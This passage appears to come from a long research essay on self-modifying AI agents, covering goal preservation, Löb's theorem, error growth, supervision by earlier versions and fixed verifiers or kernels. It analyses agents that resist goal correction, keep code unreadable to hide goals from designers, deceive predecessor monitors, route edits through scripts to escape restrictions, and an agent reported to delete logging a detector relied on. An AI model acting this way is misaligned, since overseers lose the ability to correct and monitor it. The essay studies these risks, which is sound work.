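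### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, so she never finishes the wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to pursue a goal she has, because she works towards the goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second.

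A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is necessary for getting one. This seems right if her goal is about the wall. If her goal is only to avoid failing at whatever she wants at the time, she has made no mistake. Another commenter used formulas to draw a similar distinction between an agent that scores all later times by its initial values and one that scores each time by the values it has then. The second agent would rewrite itself to have easy goals if it could, much as the hedonistic van does.

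Southan and colleagues argue that it wouldn't be irrational in this sense for AI systems to abandon their goals, but they don't predict that AI systems will do so. Their argument matters most for Omohundro's claim about almost all powerful systems, because a system nobody designed might score the future either way. The designers of a hand-written agent can settle the matter by writing a realistic value function.

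### Small errors that grow

No real agent maximises perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied ε-optimisers, agents whose choices always give an expected total no more than ε below the best they could get. They found that if such an agent can modify itself, its losses may grow exponentially.

The reason is discounting. With γ at 0.9, a score on day 45 counts for 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, of the same score today. Suppose the van's program starts a line of successors that drive the best routes for 44 days, followed by one that leaves the van in the depot for good. On the first morning, this plan is worth about 0.08 less than the best possible total of 8, so an agent with a margin of error of 0.08 might choose it. When the total is calculated from day 45 instead, the loss is the full 8.

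In general, the expected loss on day t can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1)

until it reaches the most there is to lose. In the van's case the limit is 0.08 on the first day, about 0.8 on day 23 and everything on day 45. The proof takes one step: a loss on day t counts only γ^(t−1) as much on the first day, so a first-day error of ε can conceal a much larger later loss. A version of the same agent that couldn't modify itself would stay within 0.08 of the best on every morning, because Tětek and colleagues assume that it has the same small margin of error whenever it chooses. With self-modification, nothing guarantees that the successor is as careful as the program that installed it.

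Other kinds of error don't grow like this. If the agent maximises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 a day, then with γ at 0.9 it can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 by the correct standard, and this limit is the same on every later day. If the probabilities it gives to its next observation are off by up to one percentage point, the limit is about 1.65. The loss from using the wrong discount factor also has a fixed limit. An agent with any of these errors never chooses a successor that looks worse by its own slightly mistaken standard, so the error doesn't grow. If ε is zero, the result agrees with the theorem for the realistic agent.

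The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will reach it. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody steps in to correct it. They also treat ε as a fixed ceiling on errors, whereas real errors would vary in size. How fast the loss can grow depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ at 0.999, the limit takes about 2,300 days to grow tenfold. And if the van's owners really care a hundred times less about day 45 than about today, they have lost very little. The result is worrying for designers who care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

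It does show that wanting to keep a goal isn't enough to preserve it. The agent also has to be good at choosing successors, and a fixed standard of "nearly optimal" may not be strict enough. An agent that knew how large its errors were might be more reluctant to modify itself, but Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about this would be subject to the same errors.

### Whether proof would help

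Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had noticed this gap earlier. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he proves that a self-modifying agent with enough computing power to maximise exactly will keep its way of choosing actions unchanged. He found no such proof for agents that have to approximate. MIRI's researchers hoped that an agent could make up for this by proving its changes safe, but Hibbard thinks "logical certainty is an illusion".

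He argues that a proof about the world has to start from assumptions about how likely different worlds are, and logic does not supply those assumptions. Even an agent that only counts how often one event followed another is assuming that its memory is reliable, and physical memory can fail. He concludes that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The proofs are also far less efficient, which he thinks would prevent intelligent behaviour.

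Because an agent can't be certain about the world, Yudkowsky proposed proving things only about the agent's own reasoning. Hibbard correctly points out that this reasoning runs on hardware, which is part of the physical world, so proofs can't provide certainty. But Yudkowsky wanted proof to stop risk from recurring with every change, not to remove it altogether, and proofs could still make each change much less risky.

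Hibbard also tries to remove the Löbian obstacle. The universe can hold only a finite amount of information, so he argues that an agent can reason about it in a theory of finite sets, which is known to be consistent. Gödel's second theorem concerns a sentence about all possible proofs, and a finite theory can't express that sentence. This seems to avoid the theorem, but the parent still has to justify relying on its successor's proofs, and it would be unable to state the general claim it needs. It could in principle check every case instead, but Hibbard accepts that a real agent won't have the resources.

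His own proposal is to estimate the risk of failure and reduce it. One agent first learns a model of the world from observation while other, safer systems act. A second agent takes over only when the estimated errors fall below a set limit. Its designers force various improvements on it so that it can learn how they affect its results before it may choose its own. This would give the agent evidence about its own errors, a kind of evidence the proving agent never uses. But the evidence would come from fairly small changes, and a large gain in intelligence may not resemble them, so Yudkowsky's objection to testing applies here too.

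### An agent that declines to improve

An agent that cares about its goal perhaps shouldn't build a successor if it can't make sure the successor will share that goal. Salib (2024) argues this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, on the grounds that smarter systems threaten the AI that builds them for the same reasons they threaten people.

He is mainly concerned with trained systems, whose learned goals may differ from the goal that people rewarded. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, a system that is rewarded for making paper clips, and makes them by bending wire, might come to value the bending. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might find casting more efficient and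 come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips but would be a failure by the first system's standard.

The first system couldn't just copy its real goal across, because that goal would be spread across billions of numbers that neither it nor anyone else can interpret. A designed agent could copy its goal more easily, since the goal is a formula in its code. Salib notes that copying can still fail if the formula refers to the agent itself. For example, an AI that gets credit only for paper clips it makes itself would create a rival if it copied that goal.

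Salib argues that recognising this danger is easier than improving an AI, and that improving an AI is easier than controlling the improved version's goals. Most people can follow the argument for the danger, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of control. So he expects an AI of roughly human ability to see the danger and stop improving itself until it has solved that problem. Even if he is right, people can go on building more capable systems, and Salib suggests that existing systems might then try to sabotage the research.

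Readers of the shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum objected that many improvements don't involve a new agent. An AI could learn more about the world, run on faster processors, make more copies of itself or train narrow tools for particular jobs. One reader said that if their own mind ran on a computer, they would be comfortable with better hardware and perhaps a built-in calculator, and that the extra intelligence might then help them prove that deeper changes were safe. Another suggested making changes in small steps and restoring a backup if something went wrong.

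Salib replied that his argument concerns changes that might alter the AI's goals in unplanned ways, and that safer changes would probably bring smaller gains. He doubted that backups would help, since a successor whose goals had changed wouldn't want to restore the old ones. His point about backups seems right unless something outside the successor controls them. But the objection narrows his conclusion considerably. An agent that cares about its goal has reason to avoid changes when it can't be confident they will preserve that goal, but it may be able to improve a lot without them, or learn to tell which of them are safe.

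### Wrong goals and unreadable code

A realistic agent protects a wrong goal just as well as a right one. Suppose the van's designers wrote "shortest" when they meant "quickest", and noticed only after the program had learned to foresee the effects of its own modification. A correction would make the van drive longer routes, which is bad by the program's present standard, so the program has a reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add two others. If designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. If they program the agent to explore, it may remove that part of its program because exploring lowers its expected score.

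Protecting its goal also gives the agent no reason to keep its code readable. Everitt and colleagues deliberately allow modifications that make a program faster while leaving its behaviour essentially the same. A realistic agent, like the updateless agents, sees no loss in switching to an unreadable program that behaves the same, and it could prefer that program if it were also faster. The goal might be written explicitly somewhere in the code, as Omohundro expects, without anyone being able to find it.

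An agent might even have a reason to be hard to read. Hibbard lists keeping secrets and confusing others with complexity among the actions that can help an agent get what it wants. If the van's designers read its code, they may find the wrong word and correct it, and the van will then stop taking the shortest routes. It would be better for the program's current goal if they couldn't read the code.

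## The view that self-modification needs no special theory

Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2014 that an agent with the right goal and good judgement can treat a rewrite of itself like any other decision under uncertainty. It does not need proofs or a special theory to choose a good successor. In his essay on Arbital, he acknowledged that nobody fully understands how an agent should reason about its own reasoning, but he doubted that this problem was especially important for safety and preferred to work on others.

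### One more thing to estimate

Christiano imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. Let U be a utility function for those values. When A considers building an agent B, it has to estimate

E[U, given that B exists]

and compare the result with the value of not building B. Since A's estimates are as good as ours, they won't be predictably too high or too low, so A will give B the right weight. If B also maximises U, A will understand that B's existence tends to be good.

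Suppose the van's program values its present routine at 100. A candidate is worth 130 if it works, and −10,000 if it turns out to ruin the firm. If the chance of ruin is p, the program should install the candidate only if

130(1 − p) − 10,000p > 100

which means that p must be below about 0.3%. The designers don't have to tell the program how careful to be, because the right amount of care follows from the goal and the estimates. Christiano therefore wasn't very worried that an AI with our values and well-calibrated beliefs would be reckless in designing its successor.

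Such an agent also doesn't need the premise that the proving agent lacked. It only has to estimate how often actions turn out well when its successor has proved them safe, and it can act on an estimate of 99.999%.

He concluded that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, because an AI that misjudged its successors would not yet reason as well as people do. He also concluded that if they don't, they can hand the problem to a human-level AI, which would be as good as people at assessing how reliable a system is.

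Christiano saw one way that doing the work early might help. If an AI needs very high confidence before each change, careful developers may fall behind competitors who let their systems' values drift, and earlier research could save the careful developers time. He suspected the saving would be small, and he didn't think anyone had yet made a strong argument that it would be large.

### Tens of changes

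Yudkowsky's case for proof assumed something like a billion changes, each with its own risk of ruining the goal. Christiano thought the relevant number was far smaller. Until AI does most of the work of designing AI, he argued, bugs are not catastrophic. After that, improvements compound quickly. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by

1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8

and 30% is fairly modest for a significant software change. An AI that is more than thirteen times as good at design will have made its builders' earlier work obsolete. So Christiano thought that even in the most extreme case people should be talking about tens of changes.

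This makes an enormous difference to the risk that each change can carry:

| Risk per change | Goal intact after 10 changes (14 times as efficient) | After 20 (190 times) | After 79 (a billion times) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

A 99% chance of surviving ten changes requires a risk of about one in a thousand per change, compared with one in a hundred billion for a billion changes. Careful engineers might hope to achieve a risk of one in a thousand without proving anything, but they couldn't confirm it by counting past successes, because ten changes are far too few to measure a failure rate that low.

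The count covers only the changes that people need to prepare for. Later versions will go on changing, and the goal has to survive those changes too. It still could if the risk falls quickly enough with each change. If the first change has a 1% chance of failing, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the total risk is about 1.1% however many changes follow. But the risk falls only if the AI gets better at checking its successors faster than they get harder to check, and Christiano's arithmetic doesn't show that it will.

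Although real developers edit their programs constantly, Christiano proposes that an AI could keep to ten changes by applying edits in batches. It could save up improvements until together they would make it 30% faster, then install them all at once. Until then, it would work at most 1 − 1/1.3, or about 23%, slower than if it had installed each improvement immediately. If the improvements arrive steadily, the average loss is roughly half that.

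A batch might still contain a million edits. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the goal, the batch would have a 63% chance of ruining it. Christiano pointed out that ordinary software doesn't behave like this. Large programs often fail, but having a huge number of small features doesn't make failure nearly certain. The failures of related changes are also highly correlated. If fifty of the van's routines use the same table of distances, an error in the table may break all fifty, but it counts as one risk rather than fifty. Batching also gives the tester a single new version to examine.

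### Old versions as supervisors

Christiano expected earlier versions of a system to watch later ones at work. If a change brings only a small gain, the old version is nearly as capable as the new one and can listen to its arguments and check its output. Changes that bring large gains are harder to supervise, but he thought very few would occur before the builders' original work was out of date.

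He worried most about bugs that give the resulting AI a motive to conceal them. Such a bug has to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimises. He thought designers could avoid such bugs much more easily than bugs in general. In computer security, attackers search for a strange input that rewrites a program to their advantage. AI development usually has no attacker, so a stray bug is more likely to cause an obvious malfunction. Designers can also choose a design that would have to pass through broken or plainly malignant versions before it became a skilful deceiver.

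The van's shortest-route candidate is an awkward case for this argument because a single wrong word changes its goal, yet it passes every test and nobody is hiding anything. But if the old routine kept running beside the new one, comparing them would reveal the error the first time roadworks made the shortest route slower, and the firm could switch back. So this kind of error is most dangerous when its first visible effect is irreversible, or when the new system detects that it is being observed and behaves differently, and either could happen with a powerful agent.

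Christiano also thought it unlikely that one unexpected situation would make several different supervisory systems fail at once, but that depends on how different they are. An earlier version shares much of its code with its successor, and both may overlook a mistake in the shared part. Correlation therefore weakens this kind of supervision, even though it makes a batch of edits safer than it looks.

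In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014), Benja Fallenstein of MIRI accepted much of the plan. Fallenstein agreed that ten or twenty improvements of about 30% had a good chance of going well if the old version kept running and checked the new one's reasoning closely enough to notice a thought like "let's deceive my predecessor". The improved agent could then invent a way of reasoning reliable enough for a longer and more radical series of changes.

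Fallenstein added that the first agent must have a clean design that its human team understands, a condition Christiano had not mentioned. Otherwise nobody could be confident that the monitors would catch every process working towards some other goal. The plan replaces proof with supervision, but each later version must still be legible at least to the version before it.

### Trusting oneself from experience

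Another worry is that designers can't hand over their standards of reasoning. If they leave out some valid way of reasoning, the first AI will treat it as an error and build successors that reject it too, which could make the mistake permanent. Christiano was sceptical. He expected an effective reasoner to accept, at least provisionally, whatever ways of reasoning lead to correct predictions. People have argued about the rules of logic and revised them to fit the facts, and he saw no reason why an AI couldn't do the same.

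He thought the same about self-trust. People trust themselves to the extent that they have found themselves trustworthy, not because of a built-in axiom that their beliefs are true. An agent should treat its own earlier judgement like the opinion of a wise colleague, as possibly strong evidence that new information can overturn. For example, it might discover that it gives a 49% probability to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". That discovery is evidence about the sentence, so the agent can change its mind.

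This is a believable description of how people behave, but it isn't yet a method. Christiano admitted it was unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what exactly it then knows. Logical induction, which came two years later, gives part of an answer, but only in the long run. Christiano's plan needs good judgement about the first ten changes.

### Robustness from many parts

Steinhardt and Amodei had raised related doubts when they met Yudkowsky in October 2013. According to the agreed summary MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt held that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI.

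Everyone in the Open Philanthropy transcript agreed that a general AI would be much harder to predict than a Mars rover. Amodei framed the choice as whether engineers should respond by trying harder to get formal guarantees or by giving up on them and thinking statistically. Steinhardt favoured the statistical approach. He thought the rover's engineers had benefited from a very restricted environment, since there isn't much in space, and he doubted that their methods would carry over to more complicated settings.

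Steinhardt gave the human brain as an example of robustness. Almost every decision involves many parts of the brain, and if a surgeon removes one part, the rest keeps working. He therefore found it hard to believe in a system whose policy-making routine gives good suggestions ten thousand times and then proposes something terrible. The world changes constantly, he said, and an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that brains do go wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and that people can't edit their own code.

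The argument from robustness is stronger for abilities than for goals, because a van-routing program that copes well with floods, strikes and new roads may still be aiming for the shortest route.

Amodei answered that he suspected many AIs with dangerous goals would also have badly mistaken ideas about the world, and would fail before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work to be safe, but that working doesn't make it safe. This doesn't refute Amodei's claim, which was only about a tendency, but a tendency gives little assurance about any particular system.

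They also doubted that developers had to build safety in from the lowest level. Amodei imagined an AI assembled from eighty modules, like Lego, and asked when the builder has to start thinking about the AI's overall goals. He wasn't convinced that a vision module was dangerous just because nobody understood how it worked inside. An AI that used one could probably learn its limitations and build similar modules itself.

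Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the start needs the least technical work, but somebody has to persuade the builders to do it. This usefully corrects the idea that safety must come first or not at all, though it leaves open how much technical work a late start would require and whether anyone would finish it in time.

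Much of the disagreement was about how legible an AI would be to people. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that people should be able to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. Steinhardt noted that programmers have to understand a system to some extent just to debug it. Amodei suggested having the AI print out the steps of a plan and the result it expected from each. Yudkowsky feared that the explanations would be too hard to follow, but said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate.

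### Program analysis against Löb's theorem

Steinhardt and Fallenstein debated the Löbian obstacle online. Steinhardt thought MIRI had not considered it concretely enough. People can predict their own future behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AI should be different. Engineers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no method can do so for every program.

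He sketched how an agent might use such methods on its own rewrites. Suppose it wants to replace the routine that chooses its actions. Let u₁(n) be the utility it would get at step n with the old routine, and u₂(n) the utility with the new one. It could try to prove that

there is some N such that, for every n > N, u₂(n) > u₁(n)

This may be undecidable for arbitrary routines, but the agent can choose a new routine that is easy to analyse. The agent divides the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, then draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. Because the resulting diagram is finite, a computer can check every path through it.

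For the van, the states might be grouped by whether the battery is full, half-full, low or empty. If the new routine always returns to the depot to recharge when the battery is low, the diagram could have arrows from full to half-full, from half-full to low and from low back to full. No arrow leads to empty, so the van never runs flat, whatever addresses it receives. With this method, the agent may be unable to approve a safe routine, because a single possible low-battery state that could lead to an empty battery adds an arrow from low to empty, even if that state would never occur in practice.

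Steinhardt accepted that such proofs are fairly weak, but said that engineers had used these techniques very successfully on fairly complex systems. An agent that needed something more general could simply require a proof that every rewrite is safe. It would have to reject rewrites that are safe but not provably safe, but that didn't seem very restrictive to him.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this requirement, and that the difficulty was the Löbian obstacle, not the loss of a few unprovable rewrites. The obstacle stops the agent from approving a successor on the grounds that it follows the same rule. Steinhardt agreed that the agent can't approve a successor on those grounds, but he wanted the proof to be based on what the new routine does.

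That answer works for the van's battery, but Fallenstein had in mind an AI that builds a second AI, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. The millionth is far more intelligent than the first and uses principles nobody understood at the start, so the first can't draw a diagram of it. The first AI can only reason that each one is safe because the one before it builds only safe successors, and Löb's theorem makes this general reasoning difficult.

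In the same discussion, Christiano partly agreed with Fallenstein. He said that simple Gödel-style arguments show that we can't prove the things we want about programs that search for proofs. But he saw no need for proof here, since people can form justified beliefs about such programs in other ways.

Fallenstein didn't think that ordinary human reasoning runs into Löb's theorem either, but thought it wasn't reliable enough. Suppose researchers copied Steinhardt's brain into a computer, and the copy tried to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping his values. Fallenstein expected the copy to end up with very different values or stop working, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and declined to make a billion of them. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get enough confidence in most of the changes.

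Steinhardt confirmed that his view was roughly that human reasoning may not be safe enough for this, but that its existence suggests some similar kind of reasoning avoids Löb's theorem and is safe enough. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely.

The example of the copied brain depends heavily on the number of changes. A copy that needed only ten large changes could spend a year on each and keep the previous version running as a check, and ordinary judgement might well be enough. Fallenstein's partial agreement with Christiano a year later fits this reading, since it covered ten or twenty changes and explicitly excluded the rest of an intelligence explosion.

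### A limit on risk without proof

Steinhardt also suggested a way to survive very many changes without proving each one safe. It comes from the theory of martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Suppose we can give the agent a score X between 0 and 1 that reaches 0 only in a catastrophe and then stays there. The agent makes a change only if

E[X after the change] ≥ X now

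The agent's expected score at any later time is then at least its present score. Since the score can't exceed 1, the chance that it is still above 0 is at least as large as that expected score. An agent that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never having a catastrophe, however many changes it makes.

Individual changes can still be risky under this rule. An agent with a score of 0.99 may accept a change with a 1% chance of catastrophe if the change otherwise raises its score to 1. After that it can't accept any more risk, because no further gain could offset it. Steinhardt proposed that an agent should take a risk only if it expects to learn something that makes later risks smaller.

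Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, since MIRI already wanted a positive chance that no catastrophe ever happens. Steinhardt answered that restating a problem in a good framework can suggest ways to solve it. The restatement shows that formal logic isn't the only potential source of a lasting guarantee. But somebody would still have to find a score that tracks how close an AI is to catastrophe, and the agent would have to estimate it without a consistent bias. An agent whose estimates are slightly too optimistic could lose a little safety with each change without noticing.

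### The agent that has to exist first

Christiano assumes that the first agent shares our values, and given that, his conclusion about successors follows fairly easily. But an agent with good judgement preserves a slightly wrong goal just as well as a correct one. Having the agent watch its successor doesn't help, because the old version checks the new one by its own standard.

Fallenstein talked with Yudkowsky and reported that he was mostly worried about this premise. Christiano agreed that it was the main difficulty but was less convinced that a theory of stable self-modification would help with it. This seems to be a good criticism of MIRI's priorities. The tiling theorems are about preserving a goal and don't supply one. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" by systems pursuing goals, which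 concerns the same premise.

Christiano's picture still includes handing the problem to AI. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) describes the hope that AIs will work out how to keep a superintelligence under control during an intelligence explosion, and reports that Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds. This delegation is less comfortable than the one in his essay, where the AI doing the work already shared our values.

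The other premise is that the agent reasons as well as people do about everything that matters, including its successors. But AI systems may develop some abilities before others. Salib allows that an AI might be able to improve itself without being able to recognise the risks of doing so. Yudkowsky thought that programmers would probably use AI for low-level improvements on the way to human-level AI, much as they use compilers now. Christiano expected people to automate most tasks in AI research long before AI was broadly human-level. If so, some important rewrites may come from systems that don't yet have the judgement his argument requires, and people will have to supply that judgement.

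Fallenstein was more worried about this premise than about the agent's goals. If an agent has a clean design, people might find its goals in the part of its memory labelled "goals" and see that the rest of the system serves them. They can learn less from the design about whether the agent will reason well about untested problems. Yudkowsky at first suggested that fifty interesting new theorems, with proofs that top mathematicians had checked, would be strong evidence of reliable reasoning. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems doesn't test everything. For instance, the agent might discover that the concepts in its goal don't match how the world works, and have to decide what the goal now means. People also can't measure the agent's reliability by running a hundred intelligence explosions and counting how many go well.

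People can cope with problems that evolution never prepared them for, such as mathematical philosophy, but this may not show that any generally intelligent system could. Fallenstein pointed out that natural selection is much better than human engineers at making robust things. For example, trees survive with holes in their trunks, and wild animals manage to live in cities. People's steadiness in new situations may come from selection for robustness and not from intelligence as such. If so, an artificial agent could match human reasoning on every test and still lack that steadiness.

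A little evidence from trained systems bears on this. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) examines whether an AI's alignment must survive its own reflection before people can safely delegate useful mental work to it. The paper tested whether leading language models of the time tended to step back and reconsider what they were doing, and whether their preferences were unstable. Both warning signs were more common in larger and more capable models. The tests were preliminary and the models are now old, but the result counts against assuming that better reasoning alone will make an agent's goals steadier.

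## Whether part of the agent can be kept fixed

If better reasoning doesn't reliably keep an agent's goals steady, designers might prefer to prevent the agent from changing part of itself. For example, the firm could store the van's nightly test on a chip that the program can read but can't write to. People who had read the test before the agent ran would then know that the same test was still running a thousand rewrites later. Douglas Lenat protected some of the code of Eurisko, his self-modifying program of the early 1980s, and Weaver suggested limiting which code a machine may rewrite. The dispute is about whether a fixed part can keep controlling the parts that change.

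### A checker that doesn't need to trust

Soares took the untrusted suggester and trusted verifier for his agents in causal graphs from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper. All the intelligence can go into the suggester, which looks for actions and for proofs that they are safe. In the register job, the suggester might be a huge trained network, or forty thousand unreadable lines of code that rewrite themselves every night. The verifier is a short program that a person could read in full. It checks each line of the proof against the axioms and rules of T, confirms that the last line is Safe(b) for the proposed action b, and then does b.

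A faulty suggester can't cost the agent its $1000 if it can reach the registers only through the verifier. If it finds no proof, the verifier leaves the registers unchanged. If it sends a flawed proof, the verifier rejects it. Even a suggester designed to do damage couldn't find a valid proof that writing 3 and 5 is safe, because no such proof exists if T is sound. The suggester can only waste time or choose among safe actions.

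Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say the division between suggester and verifier works only where reasoning is monotonic, meaning that no new fact can overturn a proved conclusion. Proof in T is monotonic. If Safe(b) follows from ten axioms, it still follows when somebody adds an eleventh, so the verifier doesn't have to check what the suggester left out.

Evidence about the world is different. Suppose the verifier may send the van over an old bridge if the bridge is at least 95% likely to be open, and that it starts out at 50%. Ten drivers have sent in independent reports, each with an 80% chance of being right. Three say the bridge is open and seven say it is closed. Each "open" report multiplies the odds that the bridge is open by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "closed" report divides them by 4. The suggester passes on only the three that say "open":

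- With those three reports, the odds are 4³ to 1, or 98.5%.
- With all ten, the odds are 4³ to 4⁷, or 0.4%.

Every report the verifier received was genuine and every step of its calculation was correct, but it sends the van to a bridge that is almost certainly closed. To avoid this mistake, the verifier would have to check how the suggester chose the reports, or search for others. The verifier would then need much of the judgement that the designers had put in the suggester, and would no longer be a short program that anyone can read. So a simple verifier is better suited to checking claims about arithmetic and code than claims about roads.

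### Why a protected goal can lose control

Designers could instead hard-wire the goal, for example by putting the van's goal in one protected line of code, "prefer the route with the lowest travel time". The 2013 paper objects that other code can ignore or reinterpret the fixed part. A rewrite could install a planner that never reads the protected line. Or it could keep a planner that reads the line but change the routine that calculates travel times so that it returns distances in kilometres. In both cases the protected line is unchanged, but the van may now take the shortest route rather than the fastest.

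To prevent this, the designers would also have to protect the travel-time routine, the map it reads and the program that updates the map. They would soon have protected most of what they wanted the agent to improve.

A verifier is harder to bypass than a stored goal if every action has to pass through it, but other code can still change the information it receives. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a self-modifying coding agent that removed the logging a hidden detector relied on, without correcting the behaviour the detector was meant to catch. They conclude that protecting the part that gives the score isn't enough.

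The 2013 paper also objects to giving an agent stricter rules for changing itself than for acting on the world. Suppose the van's program may edit its own code only with a proof, but may do anything else that it predicts will save time. It can write a small script for the office computer, and the script can edit the van's code. Under the rules, the program has only saved a file on another machine. This can happen even if the program has no goal of escaping its restrictions. If the edit would save time and the script is the easiest permitted way to make it, an ordinary search for time-saving actions will find the script. Omohundro made a similar point about agents that write interpreters.

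This is the reason for the naturalistic principle, that an agent should judge changes to itself by their consequences, as it judges its other actions. An agent that judges the script by the same standard as a direct edit gains nothing by using the script instead. Designers can still protect some of the code under this principle. But they can't rely on the protection alone against an agent with many ways to act, so the agent's ordinary standard should also give it a reason to leave that code unchanged.

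### A special rule for successors

Giving up the naturalistic principle has one big attraction, which is that it gets rid of the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the agent follows a split rule, with one test for ordinary actions and another for building successors. It may do b if T proves at least one of these statements:

- **Safety:** b is safe.
- **Succession:** b builds an agent that follows this same split rule.

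The parent can prove the succession statement by reading the successor's code. It never has to get from □Safe(b) to Safe(b), the step that Löb's theorem blocked, because the rule doesn't require a proof that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, so the design tiles. People who believe T is sound can also see that no agent in the line will choose to write a wrong pair of numbers, since it would first have to prove that doing so was safe.

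A reader of an online walkthrough of the 2013 paper proposed much the same rule and pointed out that, because the rule names T, no agent in the line can ever move to a better logic.

Other problems arise because the agent approves a successor by its description and ignores the consequences of building it. For example, the parent might store the new agent's code in the memory that holds the registers and accidentally write 7 and 19 there. The succession test would allow this. The designers could add a condition about side effects, but they would still have to define "agent". A useful successor might consist of ten programs that share the work, none of which checks a proof by itself. The split rule would reject it however well it worked, but a looser definition might allow something that only resembles a safe agent.

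The parent still can't prove that building the successor is safe. It builds the successor because the rule permits it, so if the designers made a mistake in the rule, the parent won't discover it through its own reasoning.

### Extra goals

A fixed verifier can work perfectly and still let successors acquire goals that nobody asked for. Suppose a successor takes an action b only after proving in T that b is safe and that b has some other property, Extra(b). Any proof of both can be turned into a proof of safety alone, so the parent can still establish that the successor never acts without a T-proof of safety. If the parent has a way around the Löbian obstacle, it can approve this successor as readily as an exact copy of itself. The reasoning that preserves the original goal may then make the extra one hard to remove, because the successor will approve only agents that it can prove will respect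 both properties.

A successor can also acquire a goal without adding a condition. The register agent's rule determines which actions are allowed but not which of them to take, so the successor could choose among them to serve another goal. A goal of getting the best result leaves less room, because an extra goal that makes the result any worse will fail the test. A harmless-looking extra goal can still pass if it only decides between equally good options. For instance, when two routes take equally long, the van's new routine might always choose the one that goes past a particular shop, and the proof that it picks a quickest route would still be correct.

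The designers are guaranteed only the property they proved, as with the unreadable routine that copied the customers' addresses. A person reading the code would probably wonder why the shop was there, but the suggester and verifier were designed so that nobody would need to read the suggester. If designers want readable successors, the verifier must check for readability too, and whether people can understand a program is hard to express in a formal language.

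### The case for a fixed core today

A commenter suggested to Demski that researchers could assume a fixed meta level, meaning a learning algorithm that never changes but is general enough for the system it trains to become very powerful. This might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the system would end up with good properties. The commenter thought current deep learning fits this description.

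Demski asked how anyone could be confident that such a system wasn't fully self-improving. If nobody knows what algorithm the system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. This resembles the objection to a hard-wired goal, since the learning algorithm could stay the same while something it had produced began rewriting the rest. The commenter replied that a good enough guarantee would show that any such agents were too contained to do this, but expected such a guarantee to be very hard to get. Demski prefers probabilistic results like those he and his colleagues obtained, which avoid the Löbian obstacle without assuming a fixed meta level.

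Several engineers who build self-improving systems around language models keep a core part of the system fixed. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with a "genome" of files that may be changed and a kernel that may not. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, studies records of recent runs and proposes one limited edit to the genome, with supporting evidence and a prediction of what the edit will fix. The genome includes the model's prompt and procedure, so the model can also change how it makes these edits.

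The kernel rejects any edit that changes more than twelve files or any byte of the kernel itself. It then tests the edited agent on two sets of tasks, one of which was held out from development. The edit fails if the agent does noticeably worse on either set or costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If the agent's score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review.

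*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) protects the parts of the system that judge proposed changes by limiting the language the system uses to propose them. That language has words for thresholds and blocked categories but none for the judging parts, so the system can't propose editing those parts. In one case, the system lowered a threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, which made its policy stricter, and the change went through automatically. A person would have had to approve a change that made the policy looser. An agent that writes ordinary code would be much harder to confine this way, because the protection depends on how little the language can express.

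*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) divides the work among three components. One writes changes but can't apply them, another can reject changes but not write them, and a third applies only changes that have passed both this review and a set of mechanical checks. The reviewer is a language model, even though the paper considers such models unreliable, because no mechanical rule can tell whether a new instruction teaches a general lesson or just fits a test case. This design is close to the suggester and verifier, adapted to a setting where reasoning isn't monotonic. It also helps with legibility, because all the improvements are stored in a prompt and a scorecard that people can read.

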